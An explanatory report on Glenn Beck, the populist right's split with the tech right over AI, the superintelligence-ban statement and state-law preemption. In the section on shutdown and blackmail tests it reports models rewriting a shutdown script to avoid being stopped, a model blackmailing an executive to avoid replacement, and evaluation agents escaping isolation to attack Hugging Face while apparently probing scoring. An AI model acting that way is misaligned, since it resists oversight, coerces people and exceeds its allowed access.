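# Glenn Beck and the populist right's split with the tech right over AI

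## Glenn Beck, the two camps and the superintelligence statement

Supporters of US President Donald Trump disagree about how fast companies should build artificial intelligence (AI) and who should set limits on it. One camp, the populist right, is made up of conservatives who put workers, families, faith and local control ahead of the interests of large companies. The other, the tech right, is made up of technology investors and founders who back Trump and want AI built fast under few rules. The disagreement made international news on October 22, 2025, when the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Trump's White House staff were then trying to reduce limits on AI development.

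### Beck, Bannon, Sacks and Andreessen

Beck, born in Washington State in 1964, has hosted *The Glenn Beck Program* on talk radio since 2000. He also hosted television shows on CNN's Headline News and on Fox News. He left Fox in 2011 and started his own network, which is now part of Blaze Media, the conservative media company he co-founded. Deseret News (2025) put his radio audience at around 8.75 million, the fourth largest in the country. Premiere Networks, his syndicator, cites only "millions of listeners" on 450 stations in *Glenn Beck's "The American Story" to Air as Fourth of July Special* (2026). His television program ended in 2025, according to TV Insider's *Why Did Glenn Beck Leave Fox News?*, while the radio show and a podcast continue.

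Beck has access to Trump as well as to Trump's voters. He interviewed the president at the White House for about half an hour on April 24, 2025; Roll Call published the transcript as *Glenn Beck of BlazeTV Interviews Donald Trump at the White House* (2025). *Top 3 behind-the-scenes moments from Glenn Beck's interview with President Trump* (2025), from Beck's own company, Blaze Media, called him the first member of the media to interview Trump about his first 100 days back in office. Beck traces a change in his view of Trump to a visit a few months after the 2020 election, when Trump told him that he could not sleep and felt he had let his supporters down, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck recalls the exact moment*.

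Beck is also in the AI business. In January 2026 he launched The Torch, a platform built around his collection of historical documents. Its AI "librarian", George, bases its answers on the writings of the American founders and the books and sermons they knew. Deseret News noted that Beck had long warned his audience about AI as a tool for government surveillance and for rewriting history. The superintelligence statement he signed in October 2025 would not restrict a product like George.

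Bannon ran the news site Breitbart, served as Trump's chief strategist and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he was among more than 60 Trump allies who urged the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "AI czar" when the superintelligence statement came out. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed Trump in the 2024 election. Both investors favor acceleration, the position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with little regulation.

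The two camps are loose tendencies, and some people don't fit well in either. Elon Musk signed a call for a pause in AI development in 2023 while founding his own AI company. In 2026, Trump called off the signing of a planned executive order on AI. Democracy Now! listed Musk, Sacks and Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg among those who had reportedly warned him about the order beforehand.

### What the signers demanded

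People often confuse artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superintelligence in public debate. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. An AGI could replace a competent engineer or lawyer, while a superintelligence would outdo the best people in those and almost all other fields. Many researchers think AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, since an AGI could itself work on improving AI.

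The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in".

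The prohibition covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligence privately even if it never sold it. It does not cover AI in general, and the preamble opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. Lifting the prohibition would require both scientific agreement that superintelligence can be controlled and strong public support for building it, so neither would be enough alone.

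The statement does not specify a government, agency or treaty body to enforce the prohibition, or a penalty for breaking it. It also does not explain how to measure consensus or buy-in, or whose public has to agree. It does not mention China, and a signer could have in mind either a worldwide prohibition, which would bind Chinese laboratories, or an American law, which would not. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who then led the institute, seemed to be thinking of Washington first. He told the Associated Press that he wanted to stigmatize the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in" (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Another signer, the technology critic Tristan Harris, hoped that the leaders of both the United States and China were listening.

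It is also unclear where superintelligence begins. The preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* by Hardin (2026), uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks" instead. (The institute's website dates the release to March 2026, but it went out with the statement in October 2025.) Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that beat every human at two thirds of all cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would count as superintelligence under the press release but fall well short of it under the preamble. Because the prohibition is on building superintelligence, a regulator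 would also need a test it could apply before such a system existed.

In March 2023, the institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), and none of the major companies complied. Unlike the 2025 statement, the letter had a clear threshold and an end date, and it would have halted work already under way. The statement covers a kind of system that nobody had yet built. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed the statement, read it narrowly to mean that nobody should be allowed, under present conditions, to take an action that has a substantial chance of directly creating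 a superintelligence.

### Who signed, and how the press read it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, gave the statement scientific credibility, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute also gathered signatories who agree on little else. They included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Steve Wozniak of Apple; and the British billionaire Richard Branson. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. The statement had more than 29,000 signatures when the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA reported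 on it, and later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Hardin introduced Bannon and Beck as "leading media voices" directly after Bengio and Hinton, and the statement's website listed both men among the first ten names. O'Brien took their presence as the organizers' attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. In Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin saw a sign of "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right" at a time when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts in the administration. Neither Bannon nor Beck immediately responded to his request for comment. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* focused on the unusual mix of signatories.

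Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* instead emphasized the religious right, where it found further evidence of strong concern, and pointed to Moore, one of Trump's earliest evangelical supporters. It contrasted the signatures with the stance of the White House, where Sacks had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week earlier. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that its publisher takes money from the institute.

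The organizers clearly wanted conservatives on the list, judging by the way they advertised them. There is less support for the reading that two famous hosts and a few pastors represent a larger unease. That is an inference, and the list of names doesn't justify much more than Dastin's "potentially."

### Objections and replies

The sharpest criticism came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier in 2025. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, because any concrete version of it would be much less pleasant to sign. He argued that if one country stopped, others would continue, and that stopping everyone would take a global body with nearly unchecked power, which he considered dangerous in itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed the criticism and called the text a "Stop AI"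 letter. Mowshowitz collected the exchange.

Several people answered that the public can commit to a goal before it has a plan. The essayist Scott Alexander argued that a vague statement of values lets people see how many others share them and then work out policy. He also asked why even the policy Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark offered child labor as a precedent, since reformers demanded a ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor rules are far easier to implement. Tegmark's precedent answers the complaint about vagueness well, but Ball has a point about enforcement. A country that bans child labor protects its own children whatever its neighbors do, whereas a country that bans superintelligence is still exposed to one built elsewhere.

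Ball also objected to the statement's conditions. He did not see how existing research could proceed in practice if nobody may develop the technology until it is proven safe, and he said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply asked for it never to be built. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed. He supposed that the drafters had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected to the requirement of public buy-in, asking whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met such a standard. Russell, by contrast, called the statement a proposal "to require adequate safety measures" and denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense".

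Mowshowitz replied to Krishnan's charge that superintelligence is only one part of AI. Krishnan himself did not expect even AGI soon, and if he is right, a prohibition would hardly affect the industry for years. But this reply weakens as the leading laboratories get closer to superintelligence, because the prohibition would then cover more of their ordinary work. In late July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humanity was already "in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI advances beyond people's ability to predict or direct it. Altman was delighted but Beck was not, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (2026).

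### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Both Beck and Bannon signed a second, much longer document in the spring of 2026. It grew out of several drafting workshops and a closed meeting at a New Orleans hotel in early January. Nguyen's article for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reconstructs that meeting. Tegmark invited the participants she interviewed. About 90 people came, among them church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organizers, and none of them knew beforehand who else would be there. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because in her experience companies end up dominating such gatherings. Even the least popular position in the final text was supported by 94% of attendees. The list of attendees is private,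 so Beck's endorsement does not show that he helped draft the document.

The institute released the text on March 4, 2026. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) presented it as the founding principles of a "pro-human movement". The endorsers ranged from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, to the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America. In the NBC News article *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who took part, said the signers included "reasonable techno-optimists" and "a few of us quasi-Luddites". The article discloses that its reporter held a fellowship from a center that has received money from the institute.

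*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, and just one, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the conditional prohibition from the previous October. Most of the others concern AI that companies already sell or could sell soon. Before release, chatbots would have to pass tests for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and could not exploit children's emotional attachment to a machine. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. AI systems could not receive legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold rights, own property, or sue and be sued. The signers also reject government bailouts for AI companies and want the benefits of AI shared broadly.

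These principles would mean standing regulation of the whole industry, including today's chatbots, which a prohibition on superintelligence would leave alone. That is a bigger request to make of conservatives who distrust government agencies. The longer document is also more precise about which systems to forbid: those that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. No one can test for "essentially all cognitive tasks", but an inspector could at least try to test for those abilities, though the document doesn't name an agency to do it.

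The tech right remained unconvinced. Later that March, Sacks attacked Humans First, Allen's organization and one of the endorsers, as "a censorship power play" while the group was holding a public meeting in a New York church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Trying to turn the principle into law also caused strain within the alliance. When Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, introduced a bill against superintelligence, Beck's own outlet covered it coolly. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, Chapados (2026) conceded that the bill might please critics of AI but warned that it could prove "a classic case of bloated leftism".

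## Why Beck wants superintelligence stopped

Beck warned about superintelligence more than a decade before he signed a statement against it. His 2012 book *Cowards* ends with a chapter titled "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". The forum post *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* noted that he drew on the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied the risk when few others did. *Dark Future*, which he wrote with Justin Haskins in 2023, is more about power, and presents AI as one of the technologies that global elites could use to control everyone else. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman that November, Beck told listeners of The Glenn Beck Program: "Don't fear the machine. Fear the people who are coding the machine." In a later op-ed, *Glenn: Stargate's dark truth*, he wrote that he had spent 30 years warning of centralized power and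 runaway technology, and that he had expected the showdown by 2030.

Beck fears that the wrong people will control AI, and also that nobody will. The call for a prohibition that he signed in October 2025 deals mainly with the loss of control. Much of what he has said since about China and data centers comes from his fear of the wrong people having control, and the two fears don't always lead to the same policy.

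### From AGI to loss of control

Beck believes AI will soon match people at every intellectual task, become superintelligent very quickly after that, and then improve itself beyond anyone's control. He also believes the people building it want this to happen, or at least won't stop, so he concludes that everyone else has to prohibit superintelligence now.

In July 2025, after Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4, Beck described AI as advancing from narrow AI, which does particular tasks, to AGI and then to superintelligence (ASI). Once "you hit AGI, the road to ASI could be overnight," he said in Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). In December he described AGI as "the best at" everything humans do, and superintelligence as "thousands of times smarter than the average person on every subject", according to Blaze Media's *18 months to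 dystopia* (2025). This sets a high bar for AGI, since a system better than every human at everything would already count as superintelligence under the statement Beck signed. That is partly why the step from AGI to superintelligence looks so short to him.

There is good evidence that AI is moving toward superintelligence. By December 2026, AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The "overnight" jump depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each better version makes the next improvement faster. In The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, from around June 2025, Beck said this was "six months to a year away, maximum", and that machines would then improve themselves without human help. He was right about the trend, but he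 expected human involvement to end too soon. A year and a half later, AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research, but people still directed the work.

Beck's best argument about control is that people might not dare to switch off an AI system they depend on and don't understand, even if it isn't hostile. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said that people should unplug AI systems that start talking to each other in a language no one understands. Beck agreed, and then asked what happens if the data center is the size of a city and runs the stock market or defense systems.

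In May 2026, Beck told fellow host Allie Beth Stuckey, "You're never going to be able to control it," in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck: Today's tech could make Hitler look like a rookie* (2026), adding that any safeguard would be "a baby gate". No experiment could establish that, since nobody has a superintelligence to test. The claim is also stronger than the one he signed, because if Beck is right, the statement's scientific condition for lifting the prohibition could never be met.

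### The blackmail and shutdown tests

Beck's evidence that AI already resists control comes mostly from two 2025 safety tests. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and told them after the third that a shutdown would follow. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the shutdown script to keep running. Beck read a news report about this on air and compared the machine to a creature that kills its creator.

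The blackmail result came from Anthropic. Tristan Harris, who later also signed the superintelligence statement, described it to Beck in *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?*, an interview from the summer of 2025. A model with access to a company's email learned that the company planned to replace it and an executive was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the replacement was canceled. Harris said this happened in 96 percent of cases. The researchers had invented the company, the emails and the executive to see whether a model would turn to blackmail when it had few other ways to avoid replacement. The figure measures behavior under that pressure, so it is weak evidence of how often an assistant would blackmail its owner. In its December article, Blaze Media kept the words "in safety tests" but immediately asked readers to imagine an assistant with access to their bank account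 turning on them.

An incident in July 2026 made it harder to dismiss such results as artificial. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. This supports Beck's claim that developers can lose control of their systems. It fits less well with his picture of machines fighting for their lives, because the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An expert quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also denied that the breach proved Altman's claim about the singularity.

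### Gods, mergers and faith

Beck often says that Altman believes he is creating God. In the Stuckey interview, he added that Altman wants to do this because he thinks, "strangely", that he can control the result. Beck cited no statement by Altman to support this. The claim about merging people with machines has better evidence. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and discussed what a successful merger with machines might look like.

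These motives matter less to the argument than Beck suggests, because if superintelligence is uncontrollable, a modest engineer would lose control of it just as someone trying to build a god would. They do matter to the question of who should decide. On Beck's show, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute asked who had consulted the average listener about merging with machines, and Beck answered "Nobody," a complaint an atheist could also make.

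Other parts of the case rest on faith. Beck is a member of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as Deseret News noted, and he describes AI development as the Tower of Babel in reverse. He told his audience that a machine can mimic a person's words and art, but "it cannot love. It cannot repent." Someone who believes this has a reason to keep humans in charge even if a superintelligence proved safe and useful. But the belief isn't evidence that a superintelligence would escape control, and many believers could share it and still regard AI as a manageable tool. Beck doesn't think today's chatbots have come to life. "Don't mistake output for agency," he said in another episode of The Glenn Beck Program, adding that a greater present danger is that people will "fall asleep first".

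### The interview with Max Tegmark

Tegmark came on Beck's show a few hours after the institute released the statement. In the transcript, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck asks several times how anyone could stop the race. Blaze Media later condensed Tegmark's answers into four steps: reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, recognize that the United States and China both want to stay in control, call for government regulation, and speak up in public.

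Tegmark said that companies' lobbyists spread the idea that superintelligence is inevitable because people don't resist what they think they can't stop. He pointed to human cloning, which could make money but never became a business because societies stigmatized it so heavily. When Beck said that somebody in China had done it, Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had jailed the man. They were probably thinking of He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court jailed in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos, which isn't cloning. The case still supports Tegmark's point, because China punished a scientist for crossing a line that other countries also drew.

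In the interview, Tegmark answered the China argument by distinguishing two races. In one, the United States and China compete for economic, military and technological dominance with tools they can control. In the other, which he called a "suicide race", they compete to be first to build a superintelligence that would take power away from both. He compared this to the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets competed hard for dominance but didn't attack each other with nuclear weapons. They managed this without trust, because each side knew that an attack would be suicide and that the other side knew it too. Beck agreed at once. He said China's leaders are "control freaks" and would see that a superintelligence would be running their country instead of them.

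The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in two ways. Both superpowers built enormous nuclear arsenals and only refrained from using them, whereas the statement would prohibit building superintelligence. Deterrence also worked because nobody doubted what a nuclear war would do. Beck himself says Altman expects to control a superintelligence, and if leaders in Beijing or Washington came to expect the same, they would no longer see the race as suicidal.

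Tegmark argued for regulation by citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, and Blaze Media repeated the number without saying they were American. The usual estimate is about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American, because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The correct history would have supported his point better, since requiring approval before sale protected Americans. He also noted that a sandwich shop across the street from an AI company has to pass a health inspection before it opens.

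Tegmark wanted the statement to show worried people that they were "not alone". Beck read it out, told listeners where to find it and urged them to sign and share it. He stressed how little they were committing to, saying "That's all you're signing." In the same appeal, he said that people need not be afraid of AI as long as they treat it as a tool and remain its master, but that with general intelligence or superintelligence, "you're a slave to it". This warning went further than the statement, which covers only superintelligence.

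### The amendment against AI personhood

Two months later Beck published a draft constitutional amendment, the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood". It has four clauses:

1. Neither the Constitution nor any federal or state law may recognize an AI system, or any other nonhuman intelligence, as a person, however capable or autonomous it is.
2. No such system may have legal personhood, civil rights, constitutional protections or standing "to sue or be sued". Corporations, trusts and associations keep the status they have.
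3. Congress and the states both have power to enforce the amendment.
4. The amendment doesn't prohibit the use of AI in "commerce, science, education, defense, or other lawful purposes", as long as the use gives the AI no rights or legal status.

Beck's reason is that companies will try to persuade the public that AI deserves civil rights, and "if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". He added that it could also vote. In the interview that summer, Harris had similarly proposed laws to deny AI protected speech and its own bank account. The amendment would establish that an owner may switch off or delete a system without violating anyone's rights. Because an AI couldn't be a defendant, companies couldn't shift the blame to it, and a person it harmed would have to sue the company or user behind it.

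The amendment would not stop superintelligence. None of its clauses limits what a laboratory may build, and the protection for lawful uses, which explicitly includes defense, would cover most of the work that leads there. A system that had escaped human control would not need a legal right to exist. Beck argues that people will be unable to pull the plug, but an amendment can only guarantee that they are allowed to. The second clause also leaves corporations as legal persons, so an AI that ran a company in practice could still sue and own property through it. Blaze Media conceded that the text doesn't deal with merging people and machines either. "Are you now AI, or are you a person?" Beck asked about people with brain implants.

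Adopting the amendment would normally take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The draft is best understood as a companion to the prohibition, because it would keep AI legally a thing rather than a person whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

### How his predictions have held up

Beck puts dates on his warnings, so some can be checked. In July 2025 he repeated Musk's expectation that Grok 4 would drive breakthroughs in materials science within six months and uncover new physical laws by 2027. "These are not fantasies," Beck said. If Grok 4 produced an important new material by January 2026, the discovery did not become widely known. The famous AI results of 2026 were mostly in mathematics and came largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Blaze Media article also said Grok 4 scored "100% on any test for any field" and, a paragraph later,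 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to measure progress toward AGI.

Beck also called the year after Grok 4 "the last year that we have before things get really weird". Almost exactly a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Altman announced the singularity. Beck's prediction seems to have come true, though "weird" is vague enough to fit many other years.

In the December 2025 article, Blaze Media's staff summarized Beck as predicting that by Christmas 2026, AI agents able to send emails, spend money and negotiate deals with no help would be "a standard technology". Agents can now do much of this and are standard in software work, but it is less clear that ordinary people let them spend money and negotiate on their behalf. Beck's broader forecast, that the world would be vastly different within 18 months, runs until the middle of 2027.

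### China, data centers and state laws

When Altman declared in July 2026 that humanity was in the singularity, Beck believed him. According to Blaze Media, Beck explained that the term comes from the physics of black holes, where a spacecraft that gets too close is "past the point of return" and cannot reverse its engines. "We are there," he said. "So now what do we do?" His first answer was to make sure that China doesn't control the outcome, because he thought it would use AI for surveillance. His second was that towns should bargain hard with companies that want to build data centers. He said towns could refuse, or demand an end to property tax or that the company pay for 20% of everyone's electricity, but they should not negotiate "in the darkness".

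This seems to conflict with Beck's request ten months earlier that his audience help stop superintelligence, since a prohibition would come too late if the point of no return has passed. But he may have meant only that AI in general can't be undone, which would make the two positions compatible. He can want America to win Tegmark's race for dominance, which requires data centers, and still want both countries to stay out of the suicide race.

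Some of Beck's other remarks are harder to reconcile with his wish to stop superintelligence. *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, from the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, quotes his broadcast of June 5, 2026. He said that people who simply oppose data centers are wrong and should ask how they feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". An all-powerful AI is a superintelligence, and Beck had agreed with Tegmark that China would not want one. Days before the broadcast, Blaze Media had also published his view that nobody could ever control one. On that view, the grandchildren would be no better off under an American superintelligence.

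His bargaining terms have a similar gap, since they cover taxes, electricity and openness but not what the computers are used for. A town could win every concession on his list and still have no say over whether the site helped to train a superintelligence. In July, Beck and the investor Kevin O'Leary, who had planned a huge data center in Utah, discussed whether data centers were a plague or a necessity in The Glenn Beck Program's *Is Trump Preparing Marco Rubio for Something BIG?!* (2026). In September, a segment of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026) described opinion as shifting toward building them.

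Beck was already torn between his two fears before the statement. In the summer of 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws, he told Harris that America could not let China get there first but also had to "slow down some". He was also "torn" about preemption, federal action that overrides state laws. He thought the states should be "50 laboratories" whose best ideas could move up to the federal level, but he took seriously the objection that companies can't stay competitive while navigating 50 sets of rules. Harris replied that the proposal would block state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Beck doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology. He isn't known to have taken a position on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, although his draft amendment gives the states their own enforcement power.

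### George AI

Beck created his own AI product because he distrusted other people's. In the Harris interview, his researcher Jason described catching a chatbot inventing a claim and citing a dead link as proof. Around the same time, Beck said he didn't trust anyone "at the OpenAI level" to verify what is true. George, the AI librarian on The Torch, was supposed to solve this problem of trust.

Beck promised that George would not hallucinate, or make up false statements. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* reported his explanation that it runs on an isolated server "where every document is memorized verbatim". He also said an "electric fence" keeps outside information away. The documents are registered on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to make later tampering detectable. Limiting a chatbot to good sources reduces errors but can't rule them out,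 because the system still has to select passages and reword them.

In the preview he released before the launch, Beck asked an animated George Washington in a black T-shirt about America's biggest problem. When the figure began in a formal style and offered 29 documented points, Beck told it to "dumb it down". It then said the problem was moral rather than political or economic, and that the country needed discipline, faith and character. The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* argued that Beck was presenting his own message as Washington's. It also objected to the choice of sources, which include thousands of sermons because Beck believes most of the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights came from the pulpit. Both magazines are hostile to Beck and were judging a short preview. But the criticism about selection would hold even if George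 never misquoted a document. Beck answered his critics in The Glenn Beck Program's *What Glenn's Haters Got Wrong About 'George AI'* (2025), and his standing defense is that the answers come from "first source truth" instead of modern interpretation.

None of this conflicts with the prohibition Beck signed, which does not cover products like George. Beck had been telling listeners to learn to use AI since at least March 2025, when Blaze Media's *Master or be mastered* (2025) presented his guide to it. His op-ed from that time is less consistent with the distinction he drew for Tegmark's petition, because he wrote in it that AI had already passed the point of being "just a tool" and was "becoming the master". George is harder to reconcile with his older fear of the people who code the machine, because listeners who took that warning seriously would have to apply it to Beck as well.

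## The case for building AI fast and the fight over state laws

David Sacks and Marc Andreessen both want AI built fast. Sacks mostly cites competition with China and the burden of conflicting state laws, while Andreessen mostly cites the good that AI could do and the damage he says regulators cause by delaying it. Both have pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws, and the tech right and the populist right have fought over that more than over superintelligence.

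### Sacks on China, state laws and censorship

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* gives the premise behind Sacks's case: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and collect the economic and security benefits. If that is right, a lead tends to grow, because developers who build on American chips and models bring in the money for the next generation. A law that delays American laboratories for a year does not delay Chinese ones, so the world would still get the powerful AI that the law's supporters fear, but from China.

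Sacks made this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). "I worry that we could lose the AI race," he said, if the states had 1,200 different AI laws. He called American pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and cited a Stanford report in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm.

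The survey measures how people feel, and a country can lead in AI even if its people are pessimistic. The figure of 1,200 is also closer to the number of AI bills that state legislators introduce in a year than to the number they pass, which is about a tenth of that. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said that the United States was "winning by a lot", so the laws already in force can't have done much harm. Sacks could fairly answer that many of them were new and that the harm would come later. On China, the populists' best reply is Tegmark's distinction between a race for useful tools and a race to build something nobody controls.

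Sacks also thinks that some supporters of safety rules are serving themselves. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules in their own favor, usually by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. A startup with ten employees can't pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, as a large laboratory can. But California's SB 53, the best-known state law on the most advanced models, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, describes the law as requiring safety protocols that every leading developer already writes and publishes. A startup therefore has little to fear from SB 53 alone, though it might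 from dozens of different state laws.

The censorship charge concerns laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions like hiring did not disadvantage protected groups. Sacks and the White House argue that a developer can comply only by making a model's answers less truthful. Many populists share that suspicion of the Colorado law, but a general block on state laws would also stop Republican states from protecting children or limiting how AI companies use a person's likeness.

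Sacks also doubts predictions of runaway AI. He wrote in August 2025 that "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but the best models had stayed close together. That was accurate, and close competition does make it harder for one company to dominate. It is weaker evidence that AI will stay under control, since several companies could each lose control of a system. By June 2026 Anthropic was warning that its models might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

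### Andreessen on delay and captured regulators

Andreessen set out his position in two essays in 2023, during Joe Biden's presidency and soon after the call for a six-month pause. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that every child would have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI assistant, and he named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder.

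The moral argument is stronger than the word "murder" suggests. Suppose AI would have produced a cure in 2035 and a law delays it until 2040. The patients who die in those five years die because of the law, but nobody can identify them, so no regulator answers for their deaths, whereas a regulator who approves a dangerous product can be called before a congressional committee. Andreessen concludes that governments will be too cautious unless someone counts the harm caused by waiting.

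The signers of the superintelligence statement can reply that it leaves medical AI alone, and that deaths caused by haste should be counted too. If there is even a modest chance that superintelligence would kill a large part of humanity, a few years' delay could prevent more deaths than it causes. So Andreessen's case for speed depends on his other claim, that runaway AI is a fantasy. In 2023 he defended that claim by saying that AI is code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with his view that AI has no will to survive, but not with his confidence that its owners stay in control.

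Andreessen's version of the capture argument draws on Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers made money from the ban. He compares sincere believers in AI danger to the Baptists, and executives who would welcome a licensing system that keeps out competitors to the bootleggers. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said Biden officials had told him they would allow only a few large AI companies and that he shouldn't bother funding startups. This is his account of private meetings, but it helps explain why he backed Trump. In January 2025 he brought up China again, calling the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

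Populists accept much of Andreessen's argument, since they distrust large technology companies at least as much as he does. Lichtenberg noted that Bannon's *War Room* has attacked the concentration of power among a few unelected technologists. But populists count Andreessen among those technologists. His firm would profit from lighter rules, just as an established laboratory might profit from heavier ones, so we can't judge whether a rule is good by who gains from it.

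### Preemption and two defeats in Congress

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, set one standard for everybody, or forbid the states to regulate and put nothing in place of their rules. The first attempt to preempt state AI laws took the last approach, which caused much of the anger on the populist right.

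In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year block on state AI laws. Senate supporters then tied the block to federal broadband money and tried to exempt laws on children's safety online. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had fought for protections for children and musicians, led the effort to remove the block, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the block's chief Senate sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Beck was torn about the block.

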